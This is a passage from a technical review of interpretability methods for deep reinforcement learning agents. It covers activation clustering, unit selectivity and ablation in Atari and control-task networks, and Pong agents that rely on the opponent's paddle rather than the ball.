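In Pac-Man, the clusters corresponded to the number of bricks left to eat and the player's location. The agent collected the four bonus bricks in a fixed order (bottom left, top right, bottom right, top left) and at very specific times. Zahavy and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a policy based on location, as in a maze. One cluster contained states in which the agent hid from the ghosts in a corner.

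Another cluster contained states with a bonus box on the screen. The box is worth 100 points, but the network predicted lower rewards in these states. The training method caps every reward at 1, so the box counted for no more than an ordinary brick. Examining the cluster revealed this flaw in the training setup, which the score alone would not have explained.

### Stages of the game or stages in the network?

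Zahavy and colleagues argued from these maps that the networks had learned a hierarchy without being trained to, by grouping states and linking them into *options*, which are sub-policies with their own starting and stopping conditions. Digging the tunnel is one option, and refuelling in Seaquest is another. They suggested that this hierarchy explains why deep reinforcement learning succeeds.

However, much of the hierarchy is already in the games. Bricks in Breakout don't grow back, so play can't return to digging once the tunnel is open, whatever the network computes. The number of bricks in Pac-Man can also only fall. In Seaquest, the submarine can refuel only at the surface, so every route to refuelling ends there. Clusters that followed any of these variables would form ordered stages with few links between them. The network also receives only the last few frames and has no other memory,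 so it can't store that it has started a tunnel and has to choose each action from those frames alone.

The clusters therefore support describing play as a series of stages, but they don't show that the network contains a separate procedure, or option, for each stage. To test that, researchers would need to change the supposed trigger for an option and see whether the whole sequence of actions follows.

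Zahavy and colleagues also tested whether the clusters could be used for shared control, in which a program hands the game to a human when the agent is about to do badly. They built the clusters from 100 recorded games, then estimated how play moves between clusters in the best games and in the worst. In each of 60 new games, they pressed an "eject button" once the transitions between clusters looked more like those of the worst games. Games in which the button was never pressed scored above the average for all 60, by 36% in Breakout, 20% in Seaquest and 4.7% in Pac-Man.

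No human took over in this test, so these gains come entirely from leaving out games that the program flagged. They show that moves between clusters help to predict a bad result, but not that the clusters predict it better than something simpler, such as the score so far or the number of lives left.

### Clustering the evidence for each decision

Activation vectors can contain a lot of information that is irrelevant to the action. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) instead clustered *relevance maps*, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to the score of the chosen action.

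To compute it, they start from the action's score and work backwards through the layers. Each unit passes its relevance R to the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j in the next layer. If a unit has a relevance of 8 and received 3 from one input and 1 from another, it passes 6 back to the first and 2 to the second. At the end, the relevances of all the pixels add up to the action's score.

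Lapuschkin and colleagues recorded about 95 seconds each of Breakout and Video Pinball, a little over 900 frames per game. They grouped the relevance maps by *spectral clustering*, which links each map to its nearest neighbours and looks for parts of the network with few links between them. The number of eigenvalues close to zero, in a matrix built from the links, indicates how many such parts there are, so the researcher doesn't have to pick the number in advance. They clustered the raw frames the same way.

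The raw frames formed many small groups, mostly runs of consecutive frames. This is expected, since the wall in Breakout changes slowly and each frame resembles those just before and after it. The relevance maps formed only two or three groups per game. In Breakout, a large group covered early play with the wall mostly intact, and a small, clearly separate one covered the end, when the ball was above the bricks. In Video Pinball, the agent spent the first 30% of the recording getting the ball to a target at the top right. It then spent about half of the recording bouncing the ball through a target at the top left, and these frames formed two groups, one with the ball high and one with it low.

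The contrast with the raw frames is the most useful part of this result, because *Graying the black box* has no equivalent. The contrast suggests that the network's decisions follow a few phases that are hard to find in the images alone. The Video Pinball recording offers some evidence that these phases aren't just periods of time, because play returned to the first phase near the end, when the agent lost control of the ball.

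However, the result comes from a single recording of each game. Relevance maps also tend to be brightest around the ball, so clustering them partly groups frames by ball position. A fair comparison would include clustering frames that show only the moving objects, which is close to what the difference frame in Pong shows.

### Meaning or resemblance?

In a game that always uses the same scenery, frames that mean the same thing also tend to look the same. *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* (Zhang, Lieffers and Pvarelal, 2024) argues that studies of a few Atari games therefore can't show whether a network groups frames by meaning or by their pixels. The problem appears in *Graying the black box*, where several Seaquest clusters consist of the frames after the agent dies and differ in whether the submarine appears in black and white, as drops, or not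 at all.

Zhang and colleagues used Procgen, a set of games that generate a new level for each episode. In the game Ninja, the agent runs and jumps across ledges to reach a mushroom at the far right. They found eight clusters and described each in words, though one needed two descriptions. One cluster contains the steps before a jump to a higher ledge, another the steps before a jump to a ledge at the same height or lower, and a third the approach to the right edge of the level.

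The researchers also asked 15 people to watch clips from the clusters and rate three statements from 1 to 5, such as whether the clips in a cluster consistently showed the same skill. Average ratings for the three games tested ranged from 4.1 to 4.5. These ratings are better evidence than the researchers' own judgement, but the evaluators didn't rate randomly grouped clips for comparison. For one of the statements, they were also given a description and rated whether the clips matched it, which invites agreement.

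The cluster for approaching the mushroom turned out to need a different name. It also contained an episode in which the agent went back and forth on a ledge for a long time while the right-hand wall was visible but the mushroom wasn't. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the wall, not the mushroom, triggered this behaviour. They could find this only because the levels vary.

The evidence that networks form such clusters on their own is weaker. Zhang and colleagues added a module to the agent rather than clustering the activations of a frozen, ordinary network. The module compresses the activations to two dimensions, sorts them into eight clusters, and feeds the cluster number back into the policy. They trained it together with the agent, and they report that this training makes the clusters denser. A t-SNE map of an ordinary agent's activations in CoinRun, a similar game, shows them spread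 out without clear clusters. This suggests that the module produced much of the separation.

Procgen doesn't fully separate meaning from appearance either. Two of the Ninja clusters correspond to high jumps and differ in whether the ledge below is still in view, which is a difference in the image. An untrained baseline would help, and two studies show that its results depend on the input. *Analyzing the Hidden Activations* compared trained policies with randomly weighted ones by projecting their hidden activations to three dimensions.

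*Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks* (2021) reports that the random policy showed about as much structure as the trained one when the input was a compact code that another network had already extracted from the image, but not when the input was the full image. Structure in the activations can therefore come from an orderly input.

A match between clusters and game variables can also be stronger evidence of learning in some games than in others. Anand and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read the labelled variables from the output of an image network with random weights. On a scale from 0 to 1, the classifiers scored 0.75 in the adventure game H.E.R.O., where always guessing the most common value scored 0.22. In Pong they scored only 0.17, against 0.10 for guessing. A match between clusters and ball position in Pong would therefore be stronger evidence of learning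 than a similar match in H.E.R.O., at least for networks of this type.

### Behaviours and phases of movement

Two recent studies group steps by what the agent does over time. Both deal with how to name clusters, though neither clusters the policy's hidden activations.

*Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of partly trained agents. A separate network learned to compress sequences of states and actions into a limited set of codes, and spectral clustering then grouped the codes. In Seaquest this gave ten clusters. Some have clear names, such as "moving left", "filling oxygen" and "agent killed". Four others have catch-all names, with three called "exploration variety" and one called "transition stage".

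To check the clusters, Rishav and colleagues trained an imitator on each one, a network that learns to copy the actions in that cluster. They also trained a policy on all the data. To explain one of the policy's decisions, they found the imitator whose action probabilities were closest to the policy's and attributed the decision to that imitator's cluster. They describe the attributions as highly accurate, but they support this with examples and give no accuracy figures.

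Training an imitator on a cluster can show that the cluster involves a distinctive way of acting, but it reveals little about the game situation. An imitator trained on "moving left" will match almost any decision to move left, whatever the reason. The check fails completely for clusters within one action group, because every imitator trained on an "up" cluster would learn to move up.

Rishav and colleagues tuned a clustering setting to make the results interpretable to people. Being able to interpret the clusters is therefore not independent evidence that their names are right.

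Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, studied HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that learns to run. They recorded 5,000 steps, reduced the 17 measurements of the robot's posture and speed to two dimensions with UMAP, and tried between 2 and 20 clusters. They chose 10, the number that made the next cluster most predictable.

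The clusters follow each other in a loop. The robot is in the air in cluster 0, lands on its front leg in cluster 1, pulls its rear leg forward in clusters 2 and 3, leans back in cluster 4 and takes off again in cluster 5. From cluster 5, it returned to cluster 0 in 51% of cases and went to cluster 6 in 45%. Cluster 6 begins a longer route, in which the robot lands on its rear leg or both legs before the loop starts again. Yasui and colleagues fitted a simple model of the robot's actions in each cluster. The body's rotation speed had more influence on the actions in cluster 5 when the robot was about to take the longer route.

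The paper's transition table suggests that the ten phases may just be slices of a smooth running cycle. The robot changed cluster at about 95% of steps, so a phase typically lasted one step. When clusters cut a cycle into pieces that short, the next piece is almost always predictable, so the method would favour ten clusters even if the movement were perfectly smooth, like the ring without breaks described earlier. The fork after cluster 5 is more interesting because a smooth cycle wouldn't produce it.

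Yasui and colleagues clustered data on the robot's body, not the activations of the policy's hidden layers, which have 256 units each. They conclude that the policy has acquired a phase structure internally, but any controller that made the robot run would probably produce phases of some kind. Clustering the hidden activations from the same recording would show whether the policy also separates these phases internally.

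### What splitting by action gains and loses

All of these studies put steps with different actions into the same clusters. Splitting by action first, as Phon-Amnuaisuk did, makes it easier to find several reasons for one action. A submarine in Seaquest might move up to get oxygen, to dodge an enemy or to line up a shot. Clustering only the "up" steps could separate these cases, and the conditional mutual information between cluster and oxygen level would measure how well. Without the split, k-means may miss the difference because something else, such as the stage of the game, accounts for more of the variation. It may also merge situations that need opposite actions, as happened in Pravetz's work on Breakout.

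The drawback of splitting by action is that many situations involve more than one action. Digging a tunnel in Breakout requires moving left, moving right and pausing, so it would be scattered over at least three clusters, and nothing in the clustering would indicate that they belong together. The same problem arises when a Pong paddle follows a rising ball by alternating between "up" and "still".

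The split also discards the order of events. Consecutive steps in the "up" group may come from different rallies, so a time window like the one in *Graying the black box* would no longer cover a continuous stretch of play. A stage such as refuelling, which Zahavy and colleagues recognised by how play entered and left it, would be hard to find.

Some of this can be recovered afterwards. If the steps are saved in order, the researcher can count how often each of the 15 Pong clusters follows each of the others. An "up" cluster and a "still" cluster that constantly alternate probably belong to the same situation, which their frames should confirm. The researcher can also group the same recording into 15 clusters without splitting it by action, then compare the two clusterings on each game variable. Conditional mutual information works for both clusterings because it subtracts what the action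 already reveals about the variable.

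## Do single units specialise by action, and does play depend on them?

Clustering time steps can't test Phon-Amnuaisuk's claim that the hidden units form three sets, one per action. The claim also mixes two ideas. A unit has *action selectivity* if its activation differs between action groups, which can be measured from a recording. *Functional specialisation* is a stronger claim that the unit does a particular job for the policy, so play should get worse in a particular way without it. Testing this requires changing the network, usually by *ablation*. The researcher switches off chosen units, typically by setting their activations to zero, and measures how play changes.

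A unit's action selectivity is a poor predictor of how much play depends on that unit. In the clearest example, removing a unit with almost no action selectivity lowers a Pong agent's average margin by 12 points.

### Measuring selectivity

The *Fisher ratio* compares how much a unit's average activation varies between action groups with how much its activation varies within them:

F = Σₐ nₐ(mₐ − m)² / Σₐ Σ(i in a) (hᵢ − mₐ)²

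Here hᵢ is the unit's activation at step i, nₐ is the number of steps with action a, mₐ is the unit's average over those steps, and m is its average over all steps. The ratio F is 0 if the unit has the same average for every action, and it has no upper limit. The action accounts for F/(1 + F) of the unit's variance, or half of it when F is 1. Some versions of the formula weight the actions differently, which makes ratios from different papers hard to compare.

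Correlation is more convenient when actions are continuous, such as how hard to push a cart. It is +1 if the unit's activation rises in a straight line with the action, −1 if it falls in a straight line, and 0 if there is no straight-line relationship. For discrete actions, such as those in Pong, a researcher can code "up" as 1 and the other actions as 0. Correlation can miss selectivity, because a unit that is active for hard pushes in both directions and inactive for gentle ones can have a correlation of zero.

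Both measures need an untrained network as a baseline, because even with random weights, a unit with a large outgoing weight to "up" will tend to be more active at the steps when the network chooses "up".

### A unit with zero selectivity that the agent needs

Suppose a network has two units, h₁ = s + c and h₂ = c, where s is +1 or −1, c is 2 or 4, and all four combinations are equally common. The agent moves up if h₁ exceeds h₂ and down otherwise. You can think of h₁ as the height of the ball, h₂ as the height of the paddle, and s as whether the ball is above or below the paddle.

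| s | c | h₁ (ball) | h₂ (paddle) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Up |
| +1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | Up |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Down |
| −1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | Down |

Unit h₁ averages 4 when the agent moves up and 2 when it moves down. Its Fisher ratio is 1 and its correlation with "up" is 0.71. Unit h₂ averages 3 for both actions, so its Fisher ratio and correlation are exactly zero.

Setting h₂ to zero makes the agent always go up, because h₁ is always positive. Setting h₁ to zero makes it always go down. Either way, the agent is wrong half the time, so the two units are equally important, although one has no selectivity. The agent can't choose the right direction from the height of the ball without subtracting the height of the paddle.

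A unit could be highly selective and still have no influence on play. If a unit in the last hidden layer has the same outgoing weight to every action, removing it changes all the scores by the same amount, which doesn't change the action probabilities.

### A Pong agent that uses three units

A real network with a similar unit appears in Norton's study of agents whose image encoder keeps its random starting weights. Two trainable layers of 64 units follow the encoder. One of these agents plays Pong at an expert level with only three active units in the first of these layers, numbers 42, 47 and 54:

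| Unit | Fisher ratio | Correlation with value |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.724 | 0.513 |
| 47 | 0.801 | 0.277 |
| 54 | 0.014 | 0.516 |

The paper gives no formula for its Fisher ratio. If it uses the formula above, the action accounts for 42% of the variance of unit 42, 44% for unit 47 and just over 1% for unit 54. Yet removing unit 54 cut the agent's average score from +19.4 to +7.4, even though anyone looking for "up units" and "down units" would discard it.

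Norton explains this by saying that unit 54 encodes value, citing the correlation of 0.516. That explanation is incomplete, because unit 54 must also affect the action output. The value output helps train the network but doesn't choose actions during play, and these tests used a frozen network that always took its greedy action. If unit 54 influenced only the value output, removing it wouldn't have changed any moves.

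The correlation doesn't set unit 54 apart either, because unit 42 has nearly the same correlation and is strongly selective for action. Norton adds that a small network can predict the value from all three units almost perfectly (R² = 0.993). This is expected if the value is the agent's own estimate, because the agent computes that estimate from this layer, where the other 61 units are almost inactive.

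Unit 54 may instead work like the paddle height in the two-unit example, by changing which action the activations of units 42 and 47 indicate. Or zero may be an unusual value for this unit. If its output is normally large, setting it to zero shifts everything the next layer receives. Replacing the output with its average would help distinguish these explanations. Three units give only seven combinations to remove, so testing them all would take little compute, but the paper gives no figures for removing unit 42 or unit 47 alone.

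Norton also reports the distances between the centroids of the three action groups: 127.3 between "up" and "down", 107.2 between "up" and "still", and 20.5 between "down" and "still". The two shorter distances add up to 127.7, almost exactly the longest one, so the centroids lie nearly on a straight line with "still" between "up" and "down". This is the natural order of the actions, unlike the equal distances that action collapse would produce. "Still" is much closer to "down" than to "up", and Norton takes this to mean that the network barely distinguishes "still" from "down" in this layer. Norton doesn't report the spread within each group, so it is hard to say how well the groups separate.

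This agent is far from typical, because Pong agents with a normally trained encoder use nearly all the units in this layer. Nobody has published a comparable unit-by-unit account of one of these ordinary agents. A three-unit network shows that a unit with no selectivity can matter, but not how often this happens in ordinary networks.

### When removing every active unit changes nothing

Norton's main test sets all the active units of a layer to zero together. In Pong, this always brought the score down to −21, whether the agent had one active unit or 64. That result is nearly guaranteed, because the rest of the network then receives practically the same input at every step and always picks the same action, and a paddle that always makes the same move loses. The score was also −21 in agents that had barely started training, two of which already lost every point with all their units intact.

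The game Freeway is more revealing. The player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic, and simply pressing "up" all the time earns about 65% of the best possible score, or roughly 22 points. These are six of Norton's agents:

| Agent | Active units in first layer | Score | Without those units | Without the next layer's active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, random encoder | 4 | 22.0 | 21.9 | 21.9 |
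| B, random encoder | 2 | 22.7 | 21.1 | 21.3 |
| C, random encoder | 5 | 20.8 | 0.0 | 22.4 |
| D, random encoder | 2 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| E, trained encoder | 16 | 21.9 | 22.0 | 21.9 |
| F, trained encoder | 62 | 30–31 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Agents A, B and E play almost as well without their active units. Their policy is in the output layer's constant terms, which favour "up" whatever is on the screen. The units do respond to the game, and a recording might well show clusters in their activations, even though the agents don't need these units to play.

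Norton classifies agents C and D as real users of their units, because their scores drop to zero without them. Agent C's other results make this doubtful. It scored slightly better when the next layer's units were removed, since that left it always going up. When the first layer's units were set to zero, it evidently settled on some other action and never crossed the road. Those units may contribute nothing except a constant push towards "up". The drop to zero shows that the output depends on the units having roughly their usual values, but it doesn't show that they carry information about the traffic. Agent F is better evidence of real use, because it scored well above what constant movement can earn. Agents C and D could be tested by holding each unit at its average. If the scores stayed near 21, the step-to-step changes in the units' activations would be irrelevant.

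### Single units and whole layers in control tasks

Meyes and colleagues combined correlations with ablations. They trained one agent for each of three control tasks: swinging a pole up on a moving cart and balancing it, balancing a pole that starts upright on a cart, and swinging up a pendulum without a cart. Each policy network had hidden layers of 400 and 300 units. They set blocks of neighbouring units to zero, with each block covering 5% to 90% of a layer, and moved the block along the layer ten units at a time. Units are numbered arbitrarily, so each block amounts to a random selection.

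The damage depended on the layer and the task. Ablating 30% of the first layer usually hurt both agents that had to swing something up, while the agent that only balanced a pole generally kept its full score with up to half of the layer missing. In the second layer, small ablations badly hurt the two agents with a cart, while losing a third of the layer barely affected the pendulum agent. Meyes and colleagues suggest that the first layer represents how to swing up and the second how to control the cart. The results fit this explanation, but with only one trained agent per task, we can't tell whether the differences come from the tasks or from chance in training.

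In both cart-pole tasks, the agents played well when their units' activations were weakly correlated with the action. For example, when the researchers removed units 100 to 119 from the first layer of the swing-up agent, the remaining units became more strongly correlated with the action and the agent failed. In the pendulum task, good play went with strong correlations, and ablations that raised the correlations above those of the intact network improved the agent's score. Meyes and colleagues conclude that controlling a cart requires units with general roles, while swinging up a pendulum requires units with specific ones.

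The failure could easily have caused the change in correlations, rather than the other way round. The correlations come from whatever happened in each episode, and a damaged agent that has dropped its pole encounters different states and makes different movements from one that is balancing it. Feeding the damaged and intact networks the same recorded observations would remove this problem.

Single units correlated only weakly with the action, but their combined activity separated the cart's two directions. While the cart-pole agent balanced its pole, the cart kept switching direction, and the points on a UMAP map of the layer's activations jumped between two paths, one for each direction. The paths merged when the cart and pole were almost still. Similarly, neither the ball's height nor the paddle's determines the action by itself, but the difference between them determines it completely.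 UMAP can exaggerate gaps, so a classifier trained on the original 400 activations would be firmer evidence than the map.

Meyes and colleagues were surprised that very similar states gave such different activations, and suggest that the network may respond differently to the same state at different times. The network has no memory, so it can't do this. The states on the two paths must have differed in some way, perhaps in which direction the pole was falling.

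### The same dispute in image classifiers

Researchers had already argued about selective units in image classification, where the groups are classes of image instead of actions. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured selectivity with an index borrowed from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. In the two-unit example, with actions as classes, it is 0.33 for the ball height and 0 for the paddle height.

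They then set units to zero one at a time and compared the damage with each unit's selectivity index. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on small photographs it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. They also found that removing units did more damage to networks trained to memorise randomly shuffled labels than to networks trained on correct labels.

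*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing a single unit can clearly reduce accuracy for particular classes while hardly affecting overall accuracy. To test whether individual units were special, the researchers applied a random rotation to the layer, which replaces each unit with a random mixture of all of them. Removing real units had more class-specific effects than removing these mixtures. These results support a limited kind of specialisation, which an overall score can hide. In Pong, the equivalent check would be to count the changed moves separately for up, down and still.

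Leavitt and Morcos (2020) report in *Selectivity considered harmful* that removing a single unit sometimes affected a class other than the one the unit was selective for. They argue that removing units can't show whether a network needs selective units to learn a task, because the network has already learned with those units in place. They instead trained networks from scratch with an added term in the training objective that rewards or penalises average selectivity.

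Penalising selectivity did little harm. One network kept its accuracy when its average selectivity fell by a factor of about 2.5, and lost only about 2 percentage points when selectivity fell almost to zero. Another became over 2 percentage points more accurate with less selectivity. Rewarding selectivity made every network worse. Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether selectivity had shifted to combinations of units, and found that the penalty had reduced it there too.

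None of these experiments used a game-playing network, and a classifier with hundreds of classes may be organised differently from a policy with three actions. But given these results, we can't assume that a network must have selective units to perform well. The same training term would work for a policy, with action groups in place of classes.

### Searches for specialised units

Some researchers have looked for individual units with clear roles in game-playing agents. They mostly found units that respond to things in the game rather than to actions.

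In *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) released agents trained by seven methods on 55 Atari games. They watched videos of an agent playing Seaquest alongside the activations of all its units, and noticed a unit in the third convolutional layer that seemed to detect submarines. To check, they searched the agent's recorded frames for the patches that activated the unit most, which showed submarines. This confirms what the unit responds to most strongly, but not that it responds only to submarines or that the agent would play worse without it.

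They found no such unit in agents produced by evolutionary methods, which alter weights at random and keep the changes that score well. Activity in those networks seemed more spread out. Evolution may produce a different kind of solution, but the agents also behaved differently. In Seaquest, agents evolved by one of these methods got stuck in a weaker strategy and saw a different part of the game from the agent with the submarine detector. Also, failing to spot a unit in a video is weak evidence that none exists.

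Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to play capture the flag in a version of the shooting game Quake III. For each yes-or-no fact about the game, they searched for the single unit, and the threshold on that unit, that best predicted the fact over 100 matches of 4,500 steps each. They called the unit distinctly selective if the prediction was right more than 97% of the time. Their best agent had four such units, and a weaker agent trained only against itself had two. One unit was active when the agent's teammate held the flag and inactive otherwise. This information was spread over many units early in training and became concentrated in one only later.

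The 97% threshold is easy to meet for rare events. If something is true at only 2% of steps, always answering "no" is right 98% of the time, so the threshold should be compared with that guess. Meeting it also doesn't show that the agent uses the unit. If the same test is applied to actions in the two-unit example, neither unit passes, although together they determine every move. The best cutoff on the ball height predicts the move correctly in three cases out of four, and the best cutoff on the paddle height in two out of four.

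In *Local Reinforcement Learning with Action-Conditioned Root Mean Squared Q-Functions*, Wu and Ren (2025) trained networks on simplified Atari games. They noticed that units differed in how strongly they responded as the candidate action changed, and suggest that their method may encourage "specialized neurons". But their network receives the candidate action as part of its input, so its activations are bound to differ somewhat between actions.

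Units can also carry information about several objects at once, which a search for dedicated units would miss. In the Procgen game Heist, an agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, and then reach a gem. Earlier work on a simpler maze game, where cheese was the only target, had found channels (the outputs of one convolutional filter across the image) devoted to the cheese. In a Heist agent, one set of channels responds to all four targets, at different strengths. Swapping the object at the end of a corridor, while the agent repeats the same moves, shifts the average activation of these channels up or down but barely changes its pattern over time.

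The strength of the activations also affects behaviour. The agent normally goes for the blue key first in 93% of trials. Adding the same constant to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key first in 94% of trials, and it could still find its way around the maze. Shifting a whole layer goes beyond the agent's normal activity, and most of the results come from one saved version of one network. Even so, switching off one of these channels would disturb the information about every target, and no single channel would look like the "green key unit".

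### What ablation can and can't show

Setting a unit to zero can give the later layers a combination of activations that never occurred in training. The agent may then play badly because of this unfamiliar input and not because of missing information, as in the doubtful Freeway agents. Holding the unit at its average does less damage in the two-unit example, where fixing the paddle height at 3 leaves the agent with three of the four moves right instead of two. But Morcos and colleagues found that the average did more damage than zero in their classifiers. ReLU units often output zero, so zero can be the more natural value. A third option is to use the unit's activation from a different, randomly chosen step. Each value is then realistic by itself, though the combination may still not be. A result that holds for all three replacements is much more reliable than one that depends on using zero.

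Redundancy causes the opposite error. Suppose two units each add 4 to the score for "up" when the ball is high, and the score for "still" is 3. Removing either unit leaves "up" ahead by 4 to 3, so each looks useless, but removing both makes the paddle stop moving. Large networks probably contain many such copies, so we can't conclude from a harmless ablation of one unit that the agent doesn't need the information that unit carries.

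Adding up the effects of separate ablations also does not predict the effect of ablating several units together. In the ball-and-paddle example, removing either unit makes half the moves wrong, and removing both also makes half of them wrong. A researcher would have to test combinations, and a layer of 200 units has 19,900 pairs and over 1.3 million groups of three.

In a game, unlike in image classification, one changed move alters everything that follows, so a damaged agent soon reaches positions it rarely saw in training. A large drop in score can therefore come from a few wrong moves at bad moments. Conversely, many changed moves may not affect the score, for instance while the ball is travelling away from the paddle. It helps to report both how many actions change on a fixed set of recorded frames and how the score changes in actual play.

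Counting the changed actions in Phon-Amnuaisuk's Pong networks would need no new recording. The networks have a single hidden layer, so removing a unit subtracts its activation times its outgoing weight from each action's score, and no later hidden layer receives an unfamiliar input. With the 50,000 recorded activation vectors and the 600 output weights of the smaller network, a program could remove the supposed "up" units and recalculate every greedy action in seconds. If the units form three sets, many "up" moves should change and nearly all the "down" and "still" moves should stay the same. Removing random sets of the same number of units would show how much of this pattern to expect by chance.

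## Can clusters show which cue the agent relies on?

Clusters from ordinary play can't show whether a Pong agent relies on the ball or on the opponent's paddle. The game makes that paddle follow the ball up and down, so the two stay at nearly the same height, and an agent can win by lining up its own paddle with either. When researchers changed how the opponent behaves, several standard Pong agents went from winning easily to losing badly.

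### Why a longer recording doesn't help

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured how closely the ball and the opponent's paddle move together. They let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded both heights every ten frames, and found a correlation of 0.996, so the ball's height accounts for 99.2% of the variance in the paddle's height.

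One agent might move up whenever the ball is above its paddle, and another whenever the opponent's paddle is above its own. They choose different actions only when their own paddle is at a height between those of the ball and the opponent's paddle, which is rare, so their action groups are nearly the same.

Two agents that rely on different cues can also have the same clusters. Let b be the height of the ball, e the height of the opponent's paddle and p the height of the agent's own paddle. Suppose the first agent's activation vector is f(b, p) and the second agent's is f(e, p), where f is the same function. If e equals b in every recorded frame, the two agents' tables of activations are identical, and k-means must divide them identically. If the ball is high in every frame of a cluster, so is the opponent's paddle. The conditional mutual information between cluster and cue is then the same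 for both cues, and anyone naming the clusters from their frames would probably write "ball high" for both agents.

A longer recording reduces random error, but the two cues move together in the new steps too. They separate occasionally, because the opponent's paddle lags slightly behind the ball and sometimes misses it. The steps where they separate are a poor test because they are few and unusual in other ways. Many probably come just after the agent has hit a sharp shot, when the ball is moving away and the agent's next action hardly matters.

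### Agents that depend on the opponent's paddle

Delfosse and colleagues discovered the problem using agents designed to be readable. Their program lists the objects on the screen with their positions, then calculates relations between them, such as the vertical distance between two objects. A small network learns by PPO to choose actions from these quantities, and a decision tree then learns to copy the network. The tree's branches show which quantities led to an action.

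In Pong, these agents scored 17.2 on average, about the same as the 16.4 scored by ordinary convolutional agents. But the decision in the published example depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles, and the agent seemed to mostly ignore the ball. The researchers suggest that the opponent's paddle is the more reliable cue because the ball flickers on the screen.

They then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both the readable agents and the convolutional ones dropped to the level of random play. Saliency maps had not revealed this weakness, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that plays properly.

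A second test keeps the opponent visible but changes how it moves. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2024) alters Atari games by overwriting the console's memory during play. In its "Lazy Enemy" version of Pong, the opponent's paddle freezes after returning the ball until the agent hits it back. The game stores the paddle's vertical position in two memory locations but immediately recalculates one of them, so only overwriting the other works.

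PPO agents trained on ordinary Pong scored 16.0 in that game and −12.6 against the lazy opponent. Agents trained against the lazy opponent scored 18.1 against it, so the altered game is winnable.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, repeated the test with more training methods and 200 million frames of training, 20 times as many as in the *HackAtari* tests. DQN, C51, i-DQN and MDQN are all versions of the deep Q-network, and IMPALA is an actor-critic method that collects experience from many copies of the game. Each agent's score is the average of the middle half of its results over 30 matches:

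| Player | Ordinary Pong | Lazy opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| PPO, background removed from the image | 18 | 12 |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 |

A score of −15 is equivalent to losing 21 to 6, so the agent missed the ball 21 times in a match. Before, the agents had conceded only two or three points per match. An opponent that was harder to beat could make rallies longer, but it could hardly explain so many misses.

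IMPALA is the exception among the agents that received the full image. Its drop from 9 to 6 is within the margin of error, though it was a weaker player to begin with. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its training method may produce smoother updates, but they didn't test this explanation.

### Reliance or confusion?

An agent might fail against the lazy opponent only because the frames are unfamiliar, since during training it rarely saw the ball approach while the opponent stood still far from it. Blüml and colleagues respond that earlier tests of this kind made games harder, so a poor score could reflect poor adaptation, whereas they chose changes that people find easy. They let online volunteers practise for 10 to 15 minutes, then measured their scores over 15 minutes of the original game followed by 15 minutes of the altered one. Across 15 games, the 128 people they included mostly did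 better on the altered version.

For Pong, this evidence is weak. The volunteers were poor players, scoring only about five points better than random play, and the uncertainty ranges for their two scores overlap heavily (−18 to −10 and −17 to −6). They also always played the altered version last, after more practice. Even if people find a change easy, the altered images may still be unlike those the network was trained on.

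The agents trained without the background are more useful here because they saw both paddles and the same unusual combinations and still won comfortably. So unfamiliar positions alone don't necessarily ruin an agent's play, although these agents may also have learned to process images differently.

Delfosse and colleagues also retrained their readable agents without the opponent in the input. These agents scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, which shows that an agent can win without knowing where the opponent is. They could also still play when the opponent was invisible, but this was guaranteed because the opponent was never in their input.

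The scores are strong evidence that the agents depend on the opponent's paddle behaving normally, but not that they ignore the ball. Suppose an agent aims for the average of the ball's height and the opponent's paddle's height, which works well in ordinary play. If the ball arrives 40 pixels away from a frozen opponent, the agent aims 20 pixels off and misses, because its own paddle is only 16 pixels tall. An agent that uses both cues equally could therefore lose nearly as badly as one that uses only the opponent's paddle. Telling them apart requires measuring the influence of each cue separately.

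### Moving the ball and the paddle separately

To test which cue the agent relies on, a researcher can run a 2×2 test, showing a frozen network every combination of two ball positions and two opponent positions while keeping everything else the same, including the agent's own paddle and the ball's speed and direction. For each combination, the researcher records the action scores and the cluster whose centroid is nearest to the activation vector. The centroids come from ordinary play. The search for the nearest centroid has to include the clusters of every action, because if it covered only those of the action just chosen, any change of action would automatically change the cluster.

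In this made-up example, a network has two hidden units. Unit 1 outputs 10 when the ball is high and 2 when it is low. Unit 2 outputs 6 when the opponent's paddle is high and 2 when it is low. The score for "up" minus the score for "down" is unit 2's output minus 4. For simplicity, each action has one cluster, with centroids at (10, 6) for "up" and (2, 2) for "down".

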